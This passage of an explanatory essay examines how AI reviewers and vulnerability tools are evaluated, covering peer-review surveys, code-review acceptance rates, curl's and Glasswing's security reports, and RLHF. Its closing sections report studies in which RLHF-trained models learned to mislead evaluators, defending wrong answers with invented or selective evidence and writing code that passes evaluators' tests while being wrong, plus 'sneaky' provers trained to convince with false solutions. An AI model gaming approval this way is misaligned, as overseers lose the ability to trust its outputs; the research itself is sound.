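| They used some of its feedback in the final paper | 83% | 81% |
| They trusted it less than the human reviews | 53% | 62% |
| It contained wrong or misleading comments | 67% | 69% |

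Across both events, 82 percent of the authors used some of the AI's feedback and 68 percent noticed errors in it, so at least half used feedback from a review they knew was partly wrong. Most of those who noticed errors called them minor, but 16 percent of all the authors reported comments that were clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. One said the model had misread three equations and based many of its "major weaknesses" on the mistake. Another said it had asked for a test using data that the paper said was unavailable.

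Other complaints were about the model's standards more than its facts. It treated LifeCLEF's competition reports as full research papers and criticized them for lacking novelty, and it judged the workshop papers as if they were meant for a top conference. This was partly because of its instructions. Its first trial reviews for LifeCLEF were too positive, so the researchers told it to "Act more like a Reviewer 2", the proverbial name for a harsh referee. The workshop prompt asked for the standards of a top conference.

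Using some of the feedback is also a low bar, because a corrected typo counts the same as a repeated experiment. The acceptance rates that code-review tools record have the same weakness. At LifeCLEF, 25 authors used some of the feedback but only 22 called the review useful, so at least three acted on a review they did not consider useful. Most respondents had also had papers accepted, which probably made them more satisfied with the whole process. The researchers did not check whether the changes improved the papers.

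### Longer reviews get higher ratings

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested what ratings of reviews measure. They chose ten human reviews from NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, and made a longer version of each without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying the paper's abstract into the review. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the original or the longer version of one review. All had served on the conference's committee, knew the subject and had access to the paper.

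The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality. They also scored higher on all four specific qualities that people rated, although padding had improved none of them. The gain was 0.83 points for coverage, 0.37 for constructiveness, 0.31 for the support given to criticisms, and 0.25 for understanding of the paper.

People rated these four qualities on the AAAI survey's scale of −2 to +2, so the results are roughly comparable. Padding alone raised ratings of coverage by more than any gap between AI and human reviews at AAAI, including the 0.48-point gap in thoroughness. This doesn't prove that length explains the AAAI results, since respondents there complained about long reviews, and a long review with twenty different criticisms is better than one that repeats the same few. But the organizers did not vary the length of the reviews, so their survey cannot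 separate the effect of length from that of better content. Training a model on such ratings might teach it to pad.

The ratings were noisy as well as biased. Goldberg and colleagues found that people rating the same review disagreed 28 to 32 percent of the time, about as much as referees disagree about papers. Still, ratings partly reflect quality. In an older experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, referees reviewed a fictitious medical paper with deliberate flaws. Editors tended to rate reviews higher when they reported more of the flaws, though the relationship was modest.

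### Who answers, and what they want

Authors have an interest in favorable reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their papers 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending acceptance. The researchers accounted for the reviews' length and for their quality as judged by other people.

Authors preferred the AI reviews at AAAI more strongly than committee members did. This may be partly because the AI reviews made no recommendation for authors to resent. That is probably not the only reason, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones.

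The AAAI averages are also harder to interpret because authors gave 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors are generally harsher than committee members about human reviews, the difference in shares alone would make the AI reviews look better in the combined figures. Comparing ratings within each group avoids this problem.

Committee members need to know whether a paper is good enough to accept. Senior members and area chairs, who compare the reviews and recommend decisions, particularly need to know which criticisms matter most. Respondents considered the AI reviews weak at identifying these. But only 117 senior members and 12 area chairs rated an AI review, so the survey gives little evidence about these two groups.

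How useful authors find a review may also depend on whether they are free to ignore it. The computational biologist Heng Li makes this point in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). AAAI did not require authors to answer every comment in the AI review, but many journals require a reply to every point, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper. Authors may welcome a list they can skim for good ideas, but having to answer all of it could be a burden. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect the usual cycle of review and reply in a realistic setting.

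Self-selection affects all of these surveys. The 575 author responses about AI reviews at AAAI cover at most 2.5 percent of the 22,977 papers, and the people who responded may have had unusually strong opinions. If half of all authors liked the AI reviews and were twice as likely to respond as the rest, two-thirds of the responses would be favorable, regardless of the number of responses. The bias could also run the other way if people who dislike AI reviews are more likely to respond. All the respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinion of AI could also have affected their ratings. 57.8 percent said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, slightly more than the share who found them useful.

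### A blind comparison with paid experts

Hiding which review came from the AI removes that last problem. King and Worthington (2026) did this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using unusually good human reviews. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' draft papers before they go to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the service, 88 percent rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study included 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers.

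Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs each.

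GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and gave inconsistent answers on the other two. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 comparisons. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs across all the comparisons, both overall and on individual topics such as methods and writing.

The researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims from AI reviews found an error (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of 956 for human reviews (15.9 percent). This is better evidence of accuracy than any of the preferences. However, a claim counted as wrong only if the paper itself contained evidence against it, so the check could miss a false statement about other research.

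Li objects that AI models think alike, so an AI judge may favor an AI review. King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection. Turner (2026) explains in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Length and style are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

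A judge could still favor a review for raising the points the judge would have raised itself, however the review is written. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected reviews from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, models from three different companies. When they compared the criticisms in two reviews of the same paper, the overlap was 21 percent for pairs of AI reviews and only 3 percent for pairs of human ones.

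The editors' choices are some protection against this bias, but Li objects to those too. He argues that the editors had not read the papers closely, so they could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews. According to EconoTimes, they had not read the papers at all. They could see which review was clearer, more detailed and more constructive, but a confident misreading of the paper could easily have impressed them.

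King and Worthington later ran a check in which the judge received the full paper. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the AI review again won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. But the judge was an AI model, so the check does not answer Li's first objection. In a stronger test, people who know the paper well, such as its authors or specialists who have read it, would compare the reviews without knowing who wrote them. King and Worthington's paper came out nine days before Li's post, so it is not a direct response to him.

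Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, praises the researchers' many checks but relays other criticisms, including that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Two other recent comparisons, which King and Worthington cite, had conflicting results. In one, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 papers at *BMJ Open*. In the other, which covered 40 papers at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The result may depend heavily on the models, the papers and the referees.

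### Rating one criticism at a time

An overall rating combines everything a reader likes and dislikes about a review. Kim and colleagues instead divided the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into 2,960 criticisms and asked 45 scientists from matching fields to rate them. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it came with enough evidence.

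GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human referee of each paper. The AI reviews contained more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated referee's, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. A single rating would have hidden this difference between accuracy and usefulness. The researchers limited the AI reviews to five criticisms each, and they averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The higher score therefore does not mean that the AI reviews found more problems overall.

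The detailed ratings also support some of what people said at AAAI. Kim and colleagues found that exaggerating minor issues was one of three weaknesses behind most of the AI's incorrect criticisms. Separately, the AAAI organizers inserted 783 errors into copies of published papers and used another model to check whether the AI reviews caught them. The reviews caught 76 percent of the errors in correctness but only 45 percent of those in significance. AAAI respondents had likewise praised the reviews for finding technical errors and criticized their judgment of importance. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how often the reviews raised false alarms.

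Surveys are best at measuring things the respondent is the authority on, such as whether a review felt helpful, was easy to follow or had a respectful tone. These qualities can differ from scientific merit. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

A rating is much weaker evidence that a review is correct, because the respondent may not have checked it. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking a review with 30 points, like the one Li saw, would take almost five hours, and few people will spend that long before filling in a voluntary questionnaire.

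Ratings also cannot show that AI reviews lead to better decisions about papers. AAAI gave an AI review to every paper in full review, so it had no comparison group to show what the committee would have decided without the AI reviews. Even with such a group, it would be hard to say which decisions were right. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues note that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

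## What records from deployed review tools show

A company that runs a review tool can learn how people respond to it from the software's logs, without a survey. In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a shared program, the tool comments on it, and the software records whether the programmer then edited the code. The company can calculate an acceptance rate over many thousands of comments at almost no cost.

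### Comments on code at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues trained a code review tool that favors precision over recall. It checks every change that OpenAI's engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. In December 2025 its developers reported that authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments, and that over 80 percent of reactions to the comments were positive.

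Neither figure measures precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or can wait, and may act on a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. Acting on a comment was often easy, since Codex, OpenAI's coding model, helped write the fix. The reactions come only from people who chose to leave one, so they are self-selected, like responses to a voluntary survey.

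It is also hard to say whether 52.7 percent is high, because Trębacz and colleagues give only one comparison, between code written by people and code written by Codex. The tool commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human code. Because the tool uses the same underlying model as Codex, the researchers looked for signs that it overlooks the kinds of mistakes that model makes. They concluded that it was about equally effective on human and Codex code. But the 46 percent covers only mistakes that the tool flagged, so it would stay the same even if the tool missed a whole class of Codex's errors.

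They also warn that over-reliance is a serious risk, because a team might treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Such a review doesn't justify that conclusion when the tool has modest recall. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and the tool finds half of them without any false alarms. The other 90 changes get no comments, but each still has about an 11 percent chance of containing a fault, down from 20 percent. A team that stops reading those 90 changes will miss all ten remaining faults, and the tool's acceptance rate could still be 100 percent.

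OpenAI tested how often its newer review tool misses problems by checking whether it found ones that an earlier model had flagged and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones. As the researchers acknowledge, the test includes only issues that humans had already identified, so it does not penalize the newer tool for missing a fault that both the earlier model and the engineers overlooked.

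### DoorDash's objection to acceptance rates

The delivery company DoorDash also built a code-review tool, and its engineers argue that acceptance is a poor way to judge such a tool. An acceptance log covers only the comments the tool made, so it doesn't show the problems the tool missed or the sound code it was right to leave alone.

The log counts every accepted comment as a real problem and every rejected one as a false alarm, which is correct only if the engineer is always right. When DoorDash asked engineers to judge possible problems in their own code changes, the engineers often dismissed valid ones and accepted weak ones. Engineers also reject comments for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as an urgent deadline or a fix that would disturb too much other code.

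DoorDash built a benchmark, DashBench, which replays 105 past code changes through different review tools. Some changes had known problems, some had almost none, and some had to be undone or repaired by engineers after release. The changes with almost no problems test whether a tool avoids unnecessary comments.

To establish which problems were real, the company compared the original findings with the judgments of the engineers and an AI judge. Where these disagreed, people re-examined the evidence and decided. They then used those decisions to calibrate the AI judge. The process produced a list of 832 real problems. In the scores, a critical problem counts four times as much as a medium one, a high-severity problem twice as much, and a low-severity problem half as much.

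Most of the tools in the benchmark combine two models. One scans the change for suspicious places, and the other investigates them and discards claims the evidence doesn't support. The table compares two such pairs.

| | Kimi K2.6 with Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 with GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on real problems | 537 | 246 |
| False alarms | 132 | 39 |
| Weighted precision | 89.2% | 92.2% |
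| Weighted recall | 65.2% | 18.0% |
| Cost per code change | $3.81 | $3.53 |

Of the ten tools in DoorDash's results, the pair with GPT 5.5 had the highest precision and the lowest recall, while the pair with Fable had the highest recall. If engineers accepted every comment about a real problem and rejected every false alarm, the acceptance rate would be 86 percent for the pair with GPT 5.5 and 80 percent for the pair with Fable. The pair with GPT 5.5 would therefore have the higher acceptance rate in the log, even though it made less than half as many correct comments.

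Switching from the pair with GPT 5.5 to the pair with Fable would add 291 correct comments and 93 false alarms, about three correct comments for each false alarm. Under the net-benefit formula that Trębacz and colleagues use, most teams would probably want the extra comments unless the problems were trivial or the false alarms took a very long time to dismiss.

Overall recall can also be misleading. The tool DoorDash's engineers use, another pair of models, has a weighted recall of 53.6 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for GPT 5.5 alone. But for critical and high-severity problems combined, the two are almost equal, at 52.8 and 51.7 percent. GPT 5.5 alone has lower overall recall mainly because it reports few medium problems and hardly any minor ones. It costs a fifth as much and takes about three minutes instead of twelve. A team that wants to hear only about serious problems might prefer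 it, although it found 15 of the 40 critical problems, compared with 25 for DoorDash's tool.

DashBench still has the limits of an accuracy score because no engineer responds to the comments during a replay. Its list also contains only problems that a person or tool noticed, so every recall figure is probably too high.

### False reports, then too many true ones

Security reports show more clearly how much work recommendations create for the people who check them. Anyone who finds a possible vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) in an open-source program can report it to the program's maintainers, who decide whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do. Many people now use AI to find these flaws and write the reports. The most detailed account of the results comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations.

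Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of July 2025, about 5 percent of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20 percent were what he called "AI slop", and he suspected that AI had produced many of the other bad ones too. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability, while a reporter could produce a false claim in minutes.

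The curl project had paid for genuine reports since 2019, spending over $90,000 on 81 vulnerabilities. The payments also encouraged people to submit anything that might qualify. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

By then, AI was already finding real faults in curl. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the maintainers more than 200 possible problems, most of them apparently found with an AI tool called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that remarkably few were completely false and that the maintainers made about 50 fixes. They left the rest because those were wrong, too minor or a matter of opinion. Only about a quarter of the list led to a fix, roughly half of OpenAI's acceptance rate, yet Stenberg was amazed by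 the list's quality. Acceptance rates from different settings are hard to compare because they depend on how much effort people will put into fixing small faults.

The reports improved sharply in March 2026. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports identified genuine vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI. Many of the others pointed to real bugs that had no effect on security. The end of the bounty may have discouraged some bad reports, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI was probably the main cause.

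The number of reports had also doubled since 2025. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day and he was spending almost all his working days on them. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

Better reports did not reduce the work, because a real vulnerability takes longer to handle than a false one. The team can close a false report once someone recognizes that it is false. After confirming a real one, they still have to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and coordinate with the person who reported it. Most of these reports were arguably worth having individually, but the maintainers had a fixed number of hours, so each useful report took time away from other useful work.

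In June the curl maintainers decided to stop accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, said that the team needed rest after four months of huge pressure. Reporting reopened on August 3, and the first report arrived within half an hour. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, seven reports came in that week, fewer than the maintainers had feared, and one was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity.

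### Forty-five vulnerabilities or five

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities at their maintainers' request. The curl project signed up, and on November 5 it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet examined when Stenberg reported the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

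The maintainers agreed that five of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining finding was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

How accurate the scanner was depends on which of its claims one scores.

| Claim | Correct findings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| There is a problem in this code | 41 of 45 | 91% |
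| The problem is a vulnerability | 5 of 45 | 11% |
| The problem is a vulnerability of the stated severity | 4 of 45 | 9% |

(The last row is lower because the maintainers agreed that the "medium" finding was a vulnerability but rated it low.)

Whether the scanner did better than other reporters also depends on the choice of claim. Earlier in 2026, about 15 percent of the vulnerability reports curl received described genuine vulnerabilities and about 43 percent described ordinary bugs, so about 58 percent identified a real problem. A much larger share of the scanner's reports identified a real problem, but a somewhat smaller share identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that its reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

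The maintainers had also recently raised the threshold for rating a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. They made the change on grounds of usefulness. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a public catalog number, or CVE, that users around the world have to react to. Stenberg argues that this protects nobody if the flaw appears only when a program combines curl's options in a way that no real program would. The 11 percent figure therefore depends partly on the maintainers' judgment about which flaws are worth that effort.

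Labeling a bug a vulnerability creates more work, because a vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE as well as a fix. Since October 26, the curl project has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg added the 45 findings to the public list over several days to reduce the impact on the team.

He complains mainly that the reports are very long, however simple the problem, and that most of the faults are minor, theoretical ones no user ever ran into. Human reports, he says, are still much better on length. Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still pending when he published his account. If the findings stay this minor, he may reconsider taking part.

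Stenberg also sees considerable benefits in the tools. The project willingly took part in the scanning because each reported flaw is a chance to improve the program. AI reports now often include a small program that triggers the fault, which makes the claim easier to check. Writing one used to take reporters a lot of work. Stenberg's opinion of tools that comment on proposed code changes has improved too. In October 2025 he found the GitHub Copilot reviews he had tried mostly underwhelming, and the project did not use them. By May 2026 it used Copilot and another tool alongside human reviewers, and he wrote that the code would be worse without these tools.

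The 45 findings also leave out the scanner's most valuable contribution to curl. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report a flaw that the maintainers rated as high severity. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that only two others had received that rating since 2021. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading data to it, although a crash was much more likely. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version of curl two weeks early. Stenberg called the report awesome. This finding may well have been worth more than all 45 later ones combined, but it would add only one to a count of correct reports.

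### Duplicate reports

A correct report can also be useless if someone else has already sent it. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that AI reports had made the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the system's core program, "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him explaining that different people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

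If ten people correctly report the same flaw, nine of the reports add almost no value, but somebody still has to read each one closely enough to recognize the flaw. The duplicates do indicate that attackers with the same tools could probably find the flaw too, which may be a reason to fix it sooner.

According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Torvalds asked people to add something of their own by writing a patch, a piece of code that fixes the problem. Curl's experience suggests that this helps. The security company Aisle used AI to find 35 published vulnerabilities there, more than any other group or person, and its staff wrote dozens of changes to the code. Stenberg has only praise for that cooperation, even though it must have given his team a lot of work.

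### A backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's records show how much findings of software vulnerabilities can outnumber repairs. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company gives partners access to its strongest models to find vulnerabilities. As part of the project, it also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count of those findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
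|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so each row is not simply a part of the one above.)

The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate. A finding counts as correct even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. This is a reasonable definition of accuracy, but by design it doesn't account for two of the main reasons a correct report might not be useful. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

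Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is much more critical. He counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 7,349 of the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 were marked "fixed" and 4,866 were with maintainers but not fixed. Anthropic had not yet reported another 193 and had withdrawn 419. The remaining 1,654 were duplicates.

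Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's and found that the two sources count fixes differently. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 12 percent by Anthropic's count and 4 percent by Garrity's.

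The choice of count matters even more for the recent trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that only 15 more findings became "fixed" between early September and early November, and treats this as damning. But Anthropic's other count rose by 208 patches in about the same period, from 421 when Garrity (2026) examined it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Repairs were slow, but they had not come close to stopping.

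Garrity also appears to misread the duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in those two months. He takes them as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, and lists already known flaws separately. The duplicates are still a problem, because maintainers had received many of them as separate reports. The danger Garrity describes is real, but on a smaller scale. In September, he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

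His strongest evidence concerns severity. Among findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Inflated ratings do particular harm when there is a backlog, because maintainers need severity ratings to decide what to fix first, and the ratings are little help if nearly everything is marked urgent.

An accurate finding can also be useless because it never reaches a maintainer. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings the firms checked. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the confirmed bugs. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck, and OSS Scanner is partly a response. Maintainers who sign up hear about possible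 flaws sooner, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic's contractors would otherwise have done. This may be worthwhile for a large project with paid staff, but it could overwhelm one run by a few volunteers.

### What would have happened without the tool

All of these records describe what happened after a recommendation, so they cannot show its decision benefit. When an author edits code after a comment, the author, a colleague or an automatic test might have caught the fault without the comment.

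A company could measure how many fixes its tool's comments cause by hiding a random half of the comments. Suppose authors fix 53 percent of the problems described in visible comments and 20 percent of those described in hidden ones. The comments then caused a fix in about 33 percent of cases, and the acceptance rate of 53 percent overstates their effect by 20 points. Hiding a warning about a dangerous fault would be hard to defend, so the company would probably have to show all such warnings and could not measure the effect of the most important comments.

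Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report one result besides acceptance, which is that they have seen fewer code changes that later need a bug fix. This fits the idea that the tool catches faults before release, but they give no figures and no comparison with similar code that the tool did not review. The drop may have other causes, such as changes in engineers' other checks or improvements in the models that write the code. A comparison group would also help to show whether engineers had begun to read code less carefully because they trusted the tool.

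The same difficulty affects VulnCheck's argument that Anthropic's findings are of little use to attackers. The company traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. That number would be low if most of the flaws were unimportant, but also if maintainers had repaired important flaws before any attacker found them, which is the purpose of the search.

Curl's month without vulnerability reports is the closest thing to a comparison in these records. Stenberg says that it went "fine" and may have been the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they returned to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, with no emergencies to interrupt them. The reports had evidently been displacing a lot of other work, and a count of correct or accepted reports would not have shown this.

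The benefits that curl gave up in July are harder to see. Reports to other projects where Stenberg helps with security did not slow down that month, so people were presumably still finding flaws in curl too. But only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, no more than in a normal week that spring. Some of the missing reports may have been duplicates or trivial findings, and others may have described real flaws that are still in the code. At the end of July, Stenberg wrote that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

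## What happens when models are trained to be useful to reviewers

Acceptance rates and surveys are normally used to evaluate an existing tool, but developers can also train a model to raise those scores. A code-review tool can raise its acceptance rate by finding more real faults, but also by commenting only on spelling mistakes or by wording its comments so confidently that engineers stop checking them. Training favors whatever raises the score most easily, even if nobody intended it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

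### How ratings become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To train a review tool this way, a developer has the tool write several comments on each of many code changes and pays people to rate them. Training requires scores for far more comments than people can read, so the developer uses the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. The tool then writes new comments, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the tool to make high-scoring comments more likely. This cycle repeats many times without anyone reading the comments.

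The developer wants correct comments, but training steers the tool toward comments that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. If people prefer longer reviews, as they did in the experiment with padded reviews, the reward model learns that preference and the tool learns to pad. The tool may also exploit quirks of the reward model that people don't share, for example by writing gibberish that scores well. People can recognize gibberish and reject it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that output that exploits people's weaknesses is more harmful because it also gets past the people checking it.

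### Models that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such output. They used two small open models that are very weak by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers had the right answers to the questions and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

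Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after training, on 250 problems for each task, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from people's judgments of similar answers, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. For programming, the researchers did not have enough ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

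| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In programming, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, although the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

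The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But those programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed more of the full set, 58.3 percent, yet evaluators could easily find its error because the program was clearly organized.

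The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. It also selected real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Tools that show evidence without a verdict worked relatively well in *Human-AI Complementarity*, but if the model behind such a tool is trained on people's approval, it might learn to choose misleading evidence.

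The programming result is not very surprising, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will learn to pass them. That reward was only a substitute for evaluators' ratings, although it agreed with their judgments almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because developers widely use such preferences. The exact error rates are still a poor guide to current models, because a stronger model can more often earn approval with correct answers, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

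Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness itself. These models became more accurate and misled people much less than those trained on the other rewards, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model chose the right answer more often, but its recommendations were not much more useful because its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked "unsure".

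### What it costs to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this problem at OpenAI using grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

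The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, earned a reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so later verifiers were harder to fool.

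Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though no person had rated solutions during training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct substantially more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

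Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for clearer reasoning depends on how much checking improves decisions. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 cases right, but nobody can follow its reasoning, so the reviewer accepts everything and lets 10 errors through. Another gets only 85 right, but its reasoning is clear enough for the reviewer to catch 10 of its 15 errors. Only 5 get through, though the reviewer has to spend time checking and solve the 10 rejected cases some other way. If nobody checks, the first model is better.

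The method worked best when the verifier was much smaller than the prover. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation, was suitable. One a tenth of that size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with training for readability by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

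This training needs an answer key, because the prover's reward depends on whether each solution is correct. It also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, contractors got worse at spotting these solutions over the rounds, although the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. They also suggest using the wrong solutions to train models that find errors.

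### CriticGPT and planted bugs

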